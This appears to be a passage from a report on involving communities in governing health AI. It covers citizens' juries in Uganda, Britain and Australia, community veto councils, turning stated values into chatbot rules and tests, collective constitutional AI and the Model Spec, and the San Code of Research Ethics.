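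The Kampala group raised useful points about practical problems. They estimated that about 90% of Ugandans have only the most basic access to phones. People often swap SIM cards to save money and share handsets, so a text about someone's health could easily reach the wrong person. They also often prefer calls to texts. Patients keep their own paper records, while hospitals run electronic systems that don't connect to each other. But most of these points are what doctors and students believe about other people's lives.

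The two groups also discussed different things. The Kampala sessions were about phones and about networks that let hospitals analyse each other's data without pooling it. The Cambridge group talked about AI directly, distrusted systems that nobody can explain, and suggested a traffic-light code for how freely researchers may share data. The report concludes that both populations saw human contact as the cornerstone of health care. That may well be true, but the views of 16 people with medical training and 18 volunteers can't establish it for the populations of Uganda and Britain.

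### Informing them

Jurors need someone to explain a tool before they can judge it, and whoever explains it can influence their verdict. The Australian jurors received a handbook and watched videos by four experts, all of whom had co-written the study. The experts reviewed each other's drafts. After ten days, the jurors could list what they still needed to know so the researchers could find it. This gave the jurors some control, but an outside critic of medical AI among the speakers would have given them more to debate.

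The Manchester and Coventry organisers had three people with no stake in the result check all the materials for bias. Some witnesses argued for a position and others gave a neutral account. Even so, the choice of witnesses may have affected the comparison between health care and other fields. In the health scenarios, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and from a support worker for people who have had strokes. In the other scenarios, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, who would use the software rather than be subject to it. Jurors might have responded differently if they had heard from a rejected job applicant.

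The Kampala team started preparing six months before the jury. An advisory committee found out what people already knew about electronic records and what worried them. At the jury, four experts spoke about data collection, data protection and ethics, and the jurors worked through example cases. A drama group of community members living with HIV performed ten-minute sketches in English and Luganda about the benefits and risks, according to Waitt, Nakyeyune and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting citizens' jury methodology for use in Uganda*.

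A sketch can explain a data leak to someone who would struggle with a lecture on encryption. It can also persuade people more than the evidence warrants, because an audience will remember a frightened patient on stage better than a statistic about how rarely leaks happen. The Kampala team handled this reasonably well by showing both benefits and risks in the sketches.

### Deliberating

Discussion can change people's minds a great deal. Kapadi, Turner-Uaandja and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Consent to Use Real-World Data in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy*, polled the Greater Manchester jurors three times about a study called RAPID-RT. At the start, 83% agreed with a simplified opt-in, in which patients must say yes before researchers use their anonymised data. By the end, only 42% did, and 79% agreed with an opt-out, in which researchers may use the data unless the patient objects. (Jurors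 could agree with more than one option.)

The jurors gave sensible reasons. They had learned that the study wouldn't change anyone's treatment, that the data would be anonymous, and that long consent forms put off some of the patients whose data researchers most need. A survey on the first morning would have found the opposite preference. But the research team ran the jury and stood to gain from easier access to data. Two of the four discussion leaders were patients on the study team. Kapadi and colleagues admit that the team may have influenced the result, although five of the seven expert witnesses were from outside the team.

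Some participants also have more influence than others. In Uganda, people may hesitate to contradict a doctor or someone older, so the Kampala team used art to reduce the influence of hierarchy. As the jurors talked, a painter put their themes on a large canvas and discussed them with the jurors. People who didn't want to write down their reactions could record them on camera with a film crew. Waitt and colleagues report lively interaction, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much the art contributed.

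Africa has its own traditions of long public discussion. Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke describe the palaver of West and Central Africa, the baraza of East Africa and Botswana's kgotla, where any adult may speak and the chief guides the meeting towards agreement. About 48% of Africans attend community meetings, compared with 26% of Latin Americans. A health ministry could build on these habits, and people might trust a familiar kind of meeting more than a citizens' jury. But elders or chiefs usually lead such meetings, and Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke accept that political elites can capture them.

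Some techniques from the juries would help people speak freely. The Australian organisers kept reshuffling people at random into small groups, and the Manchester and Coventry jurors voted anonymously. A ministry that used a baraza to discuss an HIV chatbot could add separate sessions for women and young people, and a secret vote at the end. A large difference between the secret vote and the open discussion would suggest that some people had been afraid to speak.

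### Reaching a verdict

The Kampala jurors unanimously accepted that researchers could use electronic medical records if patients gave appropriate consent and the researchers had a clear proposal and a plan for protecting the data. A gatekeeping committee could then approve the plan. The jurors also decided that no kind of data, including data on HIV and sexual health, should get special treatment, because researchers need complete records to reach accurate conclusions. The University of Liverpool notes that this differs from other settings.

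The decision about HIV data is surprising in a country where many patients hide their diagnosis. The jurors may have reasoned that special rules for HIV add to its stigma. But someone hiding HIV from her husband is unlikely to apply for a filmed jury, so the people with the most to fear were probably absent. The verdict is decent evidence of what informed people who are open about their health would accept.

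The Manchester and Coventry jurors faced a more artificial choice between three AI systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert but could fully explain its reasoning. System B was as accurate as an expert and could partly explain its reasoning. System C was more accurate than an expert but gave no explanation. The 36 jurors voted as follows.

| Use of the AI | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C |
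|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donated kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Dealing with criminal offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In health care, 86% to 92% of jurors preferred accuracy to explanations. One group compared getting a kidney to winning a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". For job applications and crime, jurors cared more about explanations, which could help people improve their chances or challenge a biased decision.

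The jurors' choice is evidence against a blanket right to an explanation, and against the assumption that patients want what professionals want. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, though nobody asked them to give up accuracy for it. The jurors also chose on the assumption that explainable AI is less accurate. But a simple model is sometimes just as accurate, as van der Veer and colleagues point out, and then a clinic has no reason to choose the opaque one. Both health scenarios also involved urgent or scarce treatment, and a patient deciding whether to start a lifelong medicine might well want more explanation.

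The Australian jurors wrote 15 recommendations in their own words. They wanted a national charter for health AI and an independent body to make decisions about it, along with fair access, checks for bias, and continued evaluation of tools in use. Each recommendation needed the support of 24 jurors, and 13 of the 15 were unanimous. Two jurors objected to extending rights to people who are neither citizens nor residents. Another objected to making diverse training data compulsory, because a specialised dataset might serve a minority better. Publishing these objections was good practice, since a ministry told only that the jury agreed might have missed a real problem with requiring diverse data.

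However, many of the jurors' recommendations covered health AI in general, although the evidence and four example cases they had studied concerned diagnosis and screening. Demands for fairness and oversight are also easy to agree on. The British question was narrower and less realistic, but people answering it had to give something up, so their answer is more useful to someone choosing between two tools.

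Neither result necessarily holds in Kenya or Uganda. A British juror who chooses the AI system that gives no explanation can rely on a free health service and a working complaints system. A patient without these may need an explanation more, because she has no other protection, or may care about it less, because the nearest specialist is a day away. Organisers could test this at little cost by having a jury in Nairobi vote on the same three systems during one afternoon of a longer programme.

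### Did any verdict change a system?

At least one citizens' jury has changed how patients consent to research. RAPID-RT, a radiotherapy study that reuses patients' data, adopted the informed opt-out that its jury recommended, although the law didn't require any consent for research on anonymised data. Patients now hear about the study from a health professional and can read a two-page summary, listen to it or watch a video, much as the jurors advised. However, the jury did not consider an AI tool.

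The Manchester and Coventry verdict had a less direct effect. It informed guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's information rights regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute produced on explaining AI decisions. The guidance tells organisations to consider the context in which they use AI, which fits the jurors' view that health care differs from criminal justice. The Commissioner's office had helped fund the juries, so it was presumably receptive to their findings. It is hard to tell whether any hospital bought a different system as a result.

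Carter and colleagues suggest that the Australian recommendations could guide policy, but they don't report that anyone has adopted them. The organisers in Kampala wanted the jury's verdict to guide policy and practice, and the host institute's managers supported it. It is unclear whether Ugandan hospitals changed their rules. More generally, Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke point out that African governments have no legal duty to act on such assemblies' recommendations.

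RAPID-RT probably succeeded because the people who asked the question could also act on the answer. They needed a consent procedure, had not yet chosen one, and controlled the study. Most health AI projects don't meet these conditions. Strange and Davis write as co-chairs of a working group on participation at HealthAI, an agency that promotes responsible AI in health. In *Participation is The Medicine For AI Healthcare*, they point out that technology companies choose a system's data, performance thresholds and goals long before a health ministry selects it. A jury that meets when the ministry is about to sign a contract can't change the training data.

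A jury can still affect the contract. Strange and Davis want governments to use their buying power to demand independent testing, incident reports, and the right to leave the contract. They also want companies to disclose which populations their training data represent. A jury could decide which of these conditions matter most, and a ministry could refuse to buy without them, though a small country may lack the buying power to make a large company agree. The working group lists 18 members besides its co-chairs. It describes one as a patient partner, while others work for Merck and Siemens Healthineers.

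Reporting back to jurors matters even when a ministry rejects their recommendation. If the ministry explains that the recommendation costs too much, the jurors can check the figures or propose something cheaper. Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke cite survey research finding that where leaders don't respond, people stop contacting them and even vote less. Failing to respond to one jury could therefore make it harder to recruit the next.

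### A council that can stop a tool

Irfan and Sirvent (2025), in *Rethinking expertise in artificial intelligence ethics for global health*, propose permanent councils in hospitals and health ministries that would do more than advise. The councils would have seats for the people AI is most likely to harm, who could include disabled people, refugees, patients with chronic illnesses, people without insurance and community health workers. Community organisations would nominate candidates, and a public lottery would choose among them. Members would get stipends, childcare and language support. Technical experts would advise but normally not vote.

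The council would have four powers:

1. Approve a tool before a pilot and again before wider use.
2. Set minimum standards for accuracy and fairness, and limits on what patients pay.
3. Require contract terms such as independent audits and money to repair harm.
4. Suspend or retire a tool that causes more harm than a limit set in advance.

This is delegated power on Arnstein's ladder. For a tool like AI Consult, such a council could have set the rate of unsafe advice at which Penda must switch the software off. *Cognitive sovereignty and decolonial public health* similarly demands that communities should be able to veto a health AI system or insist that it be retrained.

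Irfan and Sirvent argue that technical skill is necessary for safety but insufficient, because people who have dealt with refused claims, debt or discrimination notice harms that engineers miss. This is their reply to critics they expect to say that safety depends on technical knowledge. They cite an American algorithm that underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used the cost of care as a measure of need. They think affected communities could have spotted the mistake. Perhaps those communities could have, if someone had explained in plain words that the software treated patients whose care cost little as healthy.

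Some of the council's decisions would still be technically difficult. Irfan and Sirvent's examples of fairness standards include equal error rates across groups and "subgroup calibration", which roughly means that a given result should indicate the same risk in every group. These two standards can conflict. Suppose X-ray software flags 90% of people who have TB and 10% of people who don't, in both a mining town and a farming district. If 100 of every 1,000 people in the mining town have TB, the software flags 90 people with the disease and 90 without it, so a flagged person there has a 50% chance of having TB. If only 20 of every 1,000 people in the farming district have it, the software flags 18 with the disease and 98 without, so the chance is about 16%.

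The error rates are equal in the two places, but a flagged farmer is less likely to have TB than a flagged person in the other place. A stricter cut-off for farmers would narrow this gap, but the software would then miss more farmers with TB. Engineering skill can't determine which kind of fairness matters more, so this is a suitable question for a council. But its members could answer it well only if an adviser showed them figures like these, which would give the adviser a lot of influence.

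Irfan and Sirvent do not test their proposal, and they rely mostly on American examples. Brazil has something comparable for health policy in general. Salzburg Global describes local, state and national health councils that review health plans and approve budgets, with half the seats held by community members, as the law requires. These councils show that a country can give ordinary people formal power over health care on a large scale, but they aren't evidence that such councils would be good at judging software.

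### Objections

Many critics think participation is mostly for show. A company can hold a workshop, photograph it, and then launch the product it had already planned. Arnstein reproduced a French student poster that conjugates the verb "participate" but ends with "they profit". She thought that participation without a transfer of power lets those in charge claim to have considered every side.

The RAPID-RT case shows that participation doesn't have to be decorative. Organisers can help prevent this by announcing beforehand which decisions are open, who will make them and when they will respond to the recommendations. If no decisions are open, sending people a leaflet would be more honest than taking up their time. Councils with binding powers are a stronger remedy, though Irfan and Sirvent themselves warn that institutions can buy off or absorb the activists who join them.

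Binding powers also increase the risk of capture, because they give people more reason to try to control the council. Elders could fill it with relatives, or a campaign group with like-minded members. Irfan and Sirvent try to prevent this with the lottery and conflict-of-interest rules, and they reject the idea that professional advocates can stand in for affected people. But the lottery draws only from people whom organisations have nominated, so a woman who belongs to no organisation can't be chosen, even though she may have the least protection.

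It might be better to recruit some jury members face to face from randomly chosen households, much as Afrobarometer finds people to interview. Lekalake and Buchanan-Clarke also recommend household visits to reach women and young people. Recruiting this way would cost more than asking local organisations for names, and a husband could still refuse to let his wife attend. Organisations should probably still fill a few seats, because a random group of 20 might include nobody with HIV.

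Taking part is also work. A vegetable seller who spends two days on a jury loses two days' income, while the researchers who invited her draw their salaries. Strange and Davis list other barriers, including language, disability, immigration status and fear of retaliation. The Australian jurors each got A$1,015, plus travel, meals and the loan of a computer if they needed one. The jurors in Manchester and Coventry got £500, plus £25 for expenses. Organisers should pay people in Africa too, at a rate that covers lost earnings and childcare.

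The Australian payments alone came to about A$30,000, which could buy a lot of sputum tests in a district with too few. Payment also doesn't solve the problem of asking the same few people again and again. *Public Health Responsible AI Capability (PH-RAIC) Framework* notes that communities get tired of taking part. A ministry with ten AI tools to consider could hold one jury on consent for all of them rather than ten meetings.

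The most serious objection is that people may die while a jury deliberates. Bill Gates's case for a fast rollout applies here, since a clinic without a radiologist can't wait indefinitely for a community to agree on the ethics of X-ray software. The PH-RAIC framework suggests quick consultation for urgent decisions and longer engagement for tools with larger or longer-lasting effects. This is sensible, although officials who want to avoid an argument will be tempted to classify too many decisions as urgent.

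Much of the delay comes from starting from scratch each time. The Kampala jury sat for two days but needed six months of preparation. *The precarious state of community engagement in African clinical trials*, a systematic review, describes engagement as occasional and dependent on temporary outside funding. It recommends permanent engagement teams in health ministries, with local staff and their own budgets. A team that already knew the district could bring people together in weeks.

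How long a ministry should wait also depends on what the tool is known to do. The WHO already endorses X-ray software for TB screening, so a ministry could start using it and let a jury review the cut-off after a few months, once there are results to discuss. It has less reason to hurry with a chatbot that advises pregnant women about HIV. If the chatbot revealed a diagnosis to a violent husband, the harm would be hard to undo, and the ministry might need only a few sessions with women in the district before the launch to learn that they share their phones.

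## Turning stated values into the behaviour of an AI system

Suppose a group of patients decides that a health chatbot should involve the family, but only if the patient agrees. The chatbot can't follow this until developers turn it into rules, examples and tests. At each step the developers make choices the patients never discussed, and some of what the patients meant can get lost.

### From one sentence to a working chatbot

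The developers first need a rule precise enough to apply, so they have to decide who counts as family, when the chatbot should ask, whether agreeing to tell a mother also covers a sister, and how a patient can change her mind. They might write, "Ask the patient in private before suggesting that she involve anyone, and discuss her care only with people she has named." Being specific probably helps. *C3AI* (2025), a study of how to write principles for AI models, cites earlier work in which a few general principles made a model fairly harmless, while specific ones gave finer control. But the rule no longer includes the patients' reasons. Some may have been thinking of violent husbands and others of gossiping aunts, and a developer who revises the rule next year won't know that unless somebody wrote it down.

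The next step is to write example conversations that show the model how the rule applies. Easy cases teach it little. A harder one is a message from the patient's phone asking what her tablets are for, since her husband may be holding the phone. OpenAI uses similar examples to illustrate the Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave. They usually pair an acceptable reply with an unacceptable one, often in a hard case, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Examples leave out situations that nobody imagined. If developers write them in tidy English, they also leave out the abbreviations and the mix of two languages found in patients' real messages.

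To get the model to follow the rule, developers can prompt it or train it. Prompting means sending the rule along with every conversation, as Penda Health does with its clinical guidelines in AI Consult. This is cheap and easy to change, but the model may overlook an instruction. Training on the example conversations changes the model itself, and it can go wrong in other ways. OpenAI gives four reasons why its own models don't fully follow its written rules:

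1. Training lags behind changes to the rules.
2. Training sometimes teaches the wrong behaviour by accident.
3. No training can cover every situation.
4. A model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, and then fail in new cases.

For example, a chatbot trained on many conversations that avoid mentioning husbands might stop mentioning relatives at all, even to a woman who wants her mother's help. With either method, the model usually follows the rule, but not always. Where a mistake could do serious harm, it is safer to enforce the rule with ordinary software, for example by withholding the husband's number from the chatbot so that it can't text him.

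The developers then need tests, which people from the community could write. OpenAI's method is a useful example. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations that cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Each conversation has a note on what counts as following the clause. Another OpenAI model scores each reply five times from 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7. A clinic could ask women in the district to write the conversations and notes, and to check a sample of the scores, because the model's scores may not reflect what they meant.

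The women won't all want the same reply. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to write and rate criteria for good replies to sensitive questions. One question was about the economic advantages of polygyny (one man having several wives) in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the reply to explain the Islamic context. OpenAI published the full set of criteria, including those that conflicted, and a short version with at most four compatible criteria per question. For the Senegal question, the short version kept a criterion about gender equality and dropped the one about Islam. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants, few of whom can have known rural Senegal. A clinic that shortened its own tests this way would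 tend to lose minority views.

Someone also has to decide how many failures are acceptable before release. Guo and Wolfe's scores ranged from 72% for GPT-4o, the model that AI Consult used, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. They warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the tests aren't weighted by importance or by how often a situation arises. A single pass mark has the same problem in a clinic, because a clumsy greeting and a leaked diagnosis each count as one failure. A separate, much stricter limit for leaks would be better.

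If a chatbot leaks nothing in n independent tests, its true leak rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. After 200 clean tests, that limit is 1.5%, or 150 leaks in 10,000 conversations. To bring it down to 0.1%, the clinic would need about 3,000 clean tests that resemble real conversations.

Monitoring after release can find problems that the tests missed. But a woman whose husband learned her diagnosis from the chatbot may not be able to complain safely, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that no one was harmed. Staff could read the conversations, but that would expose what patients said in confidence. A nurse might learn more by asking patients at routine visits, with no relatives in the room, whether a message has ever caused trouble at home.

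### Bringing the community into every stage

In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Lameck Amugongo, Tutaleni Asino and Nicola Bidwell propose involving the community throughout this process. They draw on Ubuntu and see trust as a relationship that people build over time, whereas most official frameworks treat it as a property that engineers can design and certify. They have four principles:

1. Communitarianism: the system should benefit everyone, especially marginalised groups, and the community should share in the main decisions.
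2. Respect for others: developers respect each person's dignity and relationships, and seek the community's consent as well as the individual's.
3. Integrity: developers are honest and consistent, do what is right even where no law requires it, and answer for harm.
4. Design publicity: developers publish what the system is for, how it works and why they designed it that way. A company could do this without releasing its code.

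They build these principles into agile development, a way of making software in short, repeated cycles, because developers already know it. Their health example is a tool that advises clinicians on prescribing antibiotics.

| Stage | Main principles | What the team would do for the antibiotic tool |
|---|---|---|
| Setting requirements | Communitarianism, design publicity | Hold workshops where patients, clinicians, pharmacists and developers agree on goals and list risks, such as clinicians relying on the tool too much |
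| Collecting data | Respect for others, design publicity | Let the community vet items such as past prescriptions, and let patients limit reuse of their data without penalty |
| Design and development | Communitarianism, design publicity | Work out with patients and clinicians what a useful explanation looks like, and record why the team chose it |
| Evaluation | Communitarianism, design publicity | Define success together, for example fewer inappropriate antibiotics without delays in treatment, and look for ways someone could use the advice to coerce a patient |
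| Deployment | Integrity, design publicity | Publish failure rates, go back to an earlier version if an update makes the advice worse, and investigate and repair any harm |

The most useful parts are probably the specific instructions to developers. Many teams would not think to keep an earlier version ready, or to test whether a tool serves some groups of patients worse. The proposal also sensibly asks people with different interests to define success together, but it offers little help if they can't agree. A patient with a fever may want antibiotics today and a pharmacist may earn money from every sale, while the resistance that overuse causes will mostly harm later patients, who can't attend the workshop.

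Amugongo and colleagues call their work a theoretical model. They did not build the antibiotic tool or measure anything, and they acknowledge that the model has no metrics for evaluating trust, so nobody knows whether a team that followed it would earn more trust or make a better tool. Measuring trust would also be an incomplete test, because people can trust bad advice, and a clinician who distrusted AI Consult's few unsafe alerts was right to do so.

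### Rules drawn from the public

The best-known attempt to train a language model on rules from the public dates from 2023. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, was already using Constitutional AI, a method in which developers write principles (the "constitution") and train a model on them. The model first revises its own answers to fit the principles. It then compares pairs of answers, and further training rewards the kind that fits the principles better.

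Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults to supply the principles instead. The participants suggested rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's suggestions, casting 38,252 votes. After removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions, the researchers had 275 statements. A simple majority vote could have let a large group outvote a small one on everything, so they sorted participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' levels of support:

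score = p₁ × p₂ × …

where each p is the estimated share of one group that agrees. There were two groups, and the effective cut-off was 0.723. A statement with 90% support in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.765 and gets in. One with 95% and 70% scores 0.665 and stays out, although most people in both groups like it. The cut-off had no deeper justification. The researchers chose it to get the same number of ideas, 95, as in Anthropic's own constitution. It would also be much harder to reach with more groups, since five groups with 90% support each give a score of only 0.59.

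About half the concepts in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. A model trained on the public's version showed less bias than one trained on Anthropic's in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes, and did about as well in language and maths. But Huang and colleagues didn't directly test whether either model followed its principles, and they left the model to settle conflicts between principles. In 2025, *C3AI* still said that no one had investigated how far such a model follows a particular principle. Guo and Wolfe have since tested a similar question, but for rules that a company wrote.

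*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective method involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring formula softens this, because either group can block a statement it dislikes. But it protects only minorities who are numerous and similar enough to form a group. Women who fear their husbands probably vote like their neighbours on most questions, so the software wouldn't identify them as a group. They also need good rules more than they need the power to block bad ones, and a rule that only they need could easily score too low.

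OpenAI has consulted a more international group. The participants who supplied the criteria for *CoVal* also ranked possible replies to each question, and another OpenAI model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. The participants included Kenyans and South Africans, but about a third lived in the United States and all could read English. The process counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, because OpenAI's staff adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed some and rejected others, without checking the final proposals with the participants.

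A proposal from Denmark would keep the disagreements on record. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, suggest marking each rule in a model's constitution as one of three kinds:

1. Settled: people discussed the rule and no serious objection remains.
2. Contested: people still disagree in good faith, so the text includes the minority's wording with equal standing.
3. Underdetermined: the text deliberately leaves the matter open until someone knows where and how the model will be used.

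With a contested rule, the model could present both views, use the majority's wording unless a local clinic chooses the other, or pass the question to a person. The second option would suit a rule about involving families. But a rule counts as contested only if a recognisable group disagrees with it, not just individuals, so the text does not record a lone dissenter's objection. The evidence is also thin, because Beltoft and colleagues tested the process only in a computer simulation. The process still worked when half the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, provided that people acting in good faith held three quarters of the seats on the deciding body. Real elders and officials may be harder to classify as acting in good or bad faith.

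### Telling the model which country it is in

Cultural prompting costs far less than training. A developer instructs the model to answer like someone from a particular country, and researchers check whether its answers move closer to that country's results in surveys of cultural values. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* mentions cultural prompting as one way to reduce Western bias.

Prompting a model to reflect a particular country's values seems to work on average. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), it brought seven of eight models closer overall to the six countries tested, though the models still fitted the United States best. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) compared models with China and the United States, and found that an English prompt naming China improved the fit with China by 29.8%. Writing in Chinese also helped. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of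 Large Language Models* (2026) used software to search for better prompts. Many countries in the surveys' "African–Islamic" group got a much closer fit, but the method still failed for some countries, so a ministry would have to check the results for its own country.

These studies measure answers to questions about values, and a model could match Kenya's survey results and still give a Kenyan woman poor advice about telling her husband. The target is also a national average, so if most people in a country want their families involved, a chatbot that imitates the typical citizen will suggest involving family to everyone, including the women who have the most reason to refuse. Naming the country might help the chatbot choose its examples and tone, but it shouldn't replace asking the patient what she wants.

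### Health questions written in Africa

Tests by African contributors can show whether a model knows enough about local medicine. *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a collection of medical questions from across the continent. *KGARevion* (2024), which tested an AI system on these questions, reports that the collection has 15,275 questions and answers covering 32 specialties, from more than 500 contributors in 16 countries. Some contributors were not clinicians.

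Such a test might catch a chatbot that omits malaria, as the one in the Nteasee survey did. It is much less suited to checking whether a chatbot respects a patient's wishes, because a model could answer every question about HIV drugs correctly and then discuss the patient's treatment with whoever picked up her phone. A ministry needs both medical questions from clinicians and conversations written by patients, with separate pass marks so that good medical answers can't make up for a breach of privacy.

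Public tests also go out of date. *KGARevion* argued that its model couldn't have seen the answers in training, because the material came from health systems whose data were not online and the model predated the collection's release. But models trained after the release may have learned the published answers, so a ministry should keep some of its questions private.

### Whose rules come first

Most clinics won't train their own model. A clinic that uses a general-purpose model inherits the rules of the company that made it, and the clinic's own rules have to fit within those. OpenAI updated its rules on 29 October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises them around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

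The Spec also ranks the people who give the model instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within both (Newsroom America (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*). For a clinic's chatbot, the developer is the clinic or the firm that builds the chatbot, and the user is the patient. OpenAI explained in March that a few hard rules bind everyone, while the rest are defaults that developers or users can change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

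The rule to involve the family only if the patient agrees fits easily with the Spec. OpenAI uses "human agency" to mean helping people understand, choose and act for themselves. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may still raise something the user hasn't considered, so a chatbot could gently ask a woman whether anyone might help her. This allows a mild relational ethics in which the patient makes the final decision.

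A ministry that wanted husbands to decide would have more trouble. Mowshowitz reports that the new text puts more emphasis on private personal information when it explains the purpose of the highest-ranking rules. An instruction to tell a husband his wife's diagnosis might therefore conflict with a rule that no clinic can change. But OpenAI's value of care includes following relevant social norms, and in some districts the norm is that husbands decide. The value of agency conflicts with that norm, so the model may have to work out which value matters more.

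People who worry about violent husbands will probably be glad of a hard rule on privacy, but a company in California wrote it, and nobody in the district had a vote. The company can also change its rules or its model after the clinic has finished testing, so the clinic should repeat its most important tests after every update. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, so a clinic can't rely on the text alone. Beltoft and colleagues prefer national open-source models whose rules a country writes for itself. This would give a government more control, but the government would have to pay for the model and do the safety work, and it could just as easily write rules that ignore minorities.

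### When people want different things

Even a ministry with full control over its model has to decide what to do when patients disagree. Imagine two communities. In community A, 48 of the 60 people want their families involved in their care by default. In community B, 12 of the 40 do. Everyone else wants to keep their care private.

| Rule | People it suits | People it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Involve families everywhere | 60 | 12 in A and 28 in B |
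| Keep care private everywhere | 40 | 48 in A and 12 in B |
| Involve families in A, keep care private in B | 76 | 12 in A and 12 in B |
| Ask each person | Up to 100 | Anyone who can't answer freely |

If the ministry bases a single rule on the overall majority, it will involve families everywhere. This imposes A's preference on B, where 70% of people don't want it, because A is larger. The rule would fail under the scoring formula from Collective Constitutional AI if the two communities were the groups, because its score would be only 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. But the ministry would still need a rule, and the formula doesn't supply one.

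Separate rules suit 16 more people, and they are the obvious choice for someone who thinks each community should live by its own values. They still do not suit 24 people, who are minorities within their own communities. Separate rules also require the chatbot to identify each patient's community. If it uses the clinic's location, it will treat a woman from B who has married into A as though she shared her neighbours' views.

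Counting how many people each rule suits also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Someone in B who wanted her family involved can usually bring her sister along herself. Someone in A who wanted privacy can't make her relatives forget what they have learned, and she may be in danger. If involving a family against the patient's wishes is w times as bad as leaving out a family she wanted involved, separate rules do 12w + 12 units of harm and privacy everywhere does 60. Privacy everywhere therefore does less harm if w is more than 4, even though it suits only 40 people. A value that high is plausible if some of the 12 people in A who wanted privacy have violent husbands.

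Asking each person avoids this trade-off if people can answer freely. Suppose that 8 of the 12 people in A who want privacy say yes to family involvement because a relative is listening. Asking still suits 92 people, more than any other rule does. But the records now show that those eight consented, which may make it harder for them to complain. A ministry that looked only at the answers would see that 56 of the 60 people in A chose family involvement, and might conclude that it no longer needed to ask.

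Some people in A may also care about what their neighbours do, as the majority did in the contraception case. A father who thinks every daughter should consult her parents won't be satisfied just because the chatbot consults him about his own treatment. If his wishes about what daughters do count, the figure of 100 is too high, but the ministry can reasonably leave those wishes out here too.

Some patients will ignore the question or say they don't know, so the chatbot still needs a default. Privacy is the safer default in both communities, because wrongly keeping information private is easier to undo than wrongly sharing it.

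## Giving a community's standards force: data agreements, ethics review and law

A clinic can make privacy the default in its own chatbot, but the company that supplies the model and the ministry that holds the records may prefer another rule. Unless breaking the clinic's rule has consequences for them, the clinic must rely on their goodwill. Communities can impose consequences by refusing to take part in research, ethics committees by refusing to approve it, funders by no longer paying for it, and courts by ordering it to stop.

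### Rules that communities write

Academics have studied the San, the first peoples of southern Africa, for centuries. San leaders came to think most of this research was neither requested nor useful, according to !Khwa ttu's *The San Code of Ethics*, a page from a San heritage centre near Cape Town. In the 1990s, for example, a South African research council patented an appetite suppressant from hoodia, a plant that San hunters chewed on long trips, and licensed it to a British company without asking the San, who won a share of the income only in 2003. In 2010, geneticists published the genomes of San men from Namibia. The men had agreed to take part, but San leaders complained that nobody had consulted them.

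Three San groups in South Africa, the Khomani, the !Xun and the Khwe, then wrote their own rules with help from the South African San Institute. Social Science Space's *Research Ethics* (2017) lists some of their other complaints, including researchers who offered bribes and companies that sold plant varieties based on San knowledge without sharing the benefits. The San Council launched the San Code of Research Ethics in Cape Town on 2 March 2017, at a conference of TRUST, an EU-funded research ethics project, according to GroundUp's *San Council launches code of ethics for researchers*.

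Researchers who want to work with the San must commit to fairness, respect, care and honesty, and get the community's approval. The San ask for respect "not only for individuals but also for the community", and for their culture and history. They add that they have sensitivities outsiders don't know about, which is a good reason to consult them before a study begins. On this view, the geneticists could have obtained valid consent from every man and still failed to respect the San. Behrens's "respect for persons" extends to a patient's relationships, but the San think researchers also owe respect to the group itself.

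Andries Steenkamp, a San leader who helped write the South African San Institute's *San Code of Research Ethics* (2018), asked researchers to come "through the door, not the window", according to the Code. The door is the San's own approval process. The Code isn't a law, so the San can't fine researchers who bypass that process, but they can refuse to work with them again and name them publicly.

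These penalties matter much less to an AI developer who already has the data than to a team that needs interviews or blood samples. Someone training a model on the genomes from 2010 needs nothing more from the San and so has little to fear from a refusal.

Businesses have used the Code too. Its values appear prominently in South Africa's agreement on rooibos tea, under which the industry pays the Khoi and San for their traditional knowledge of the plant. *The San Code of Research Ethics*, from Global Code of Conduct, calls it the biggest agreement of its kind since 1992. But South African law already required companies that profit from traditional knowledge to share the benefits, so the industry probably pays more because of the law than because of the Code.

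It is hard to tell whether researchers have behaved better since 2017. *The San Code of Ethics Versus International Ethical Guidelines* reports interviews with 12 biomedical researchers in South Africa, who saw important similarities between the Code and international rules such as the Declaration of Helsinki. If they are right, a careful team should find the Code easy to follow. But the San would be better judges than the researchers interviewed of whether visiting researchers now treat them with more respect.

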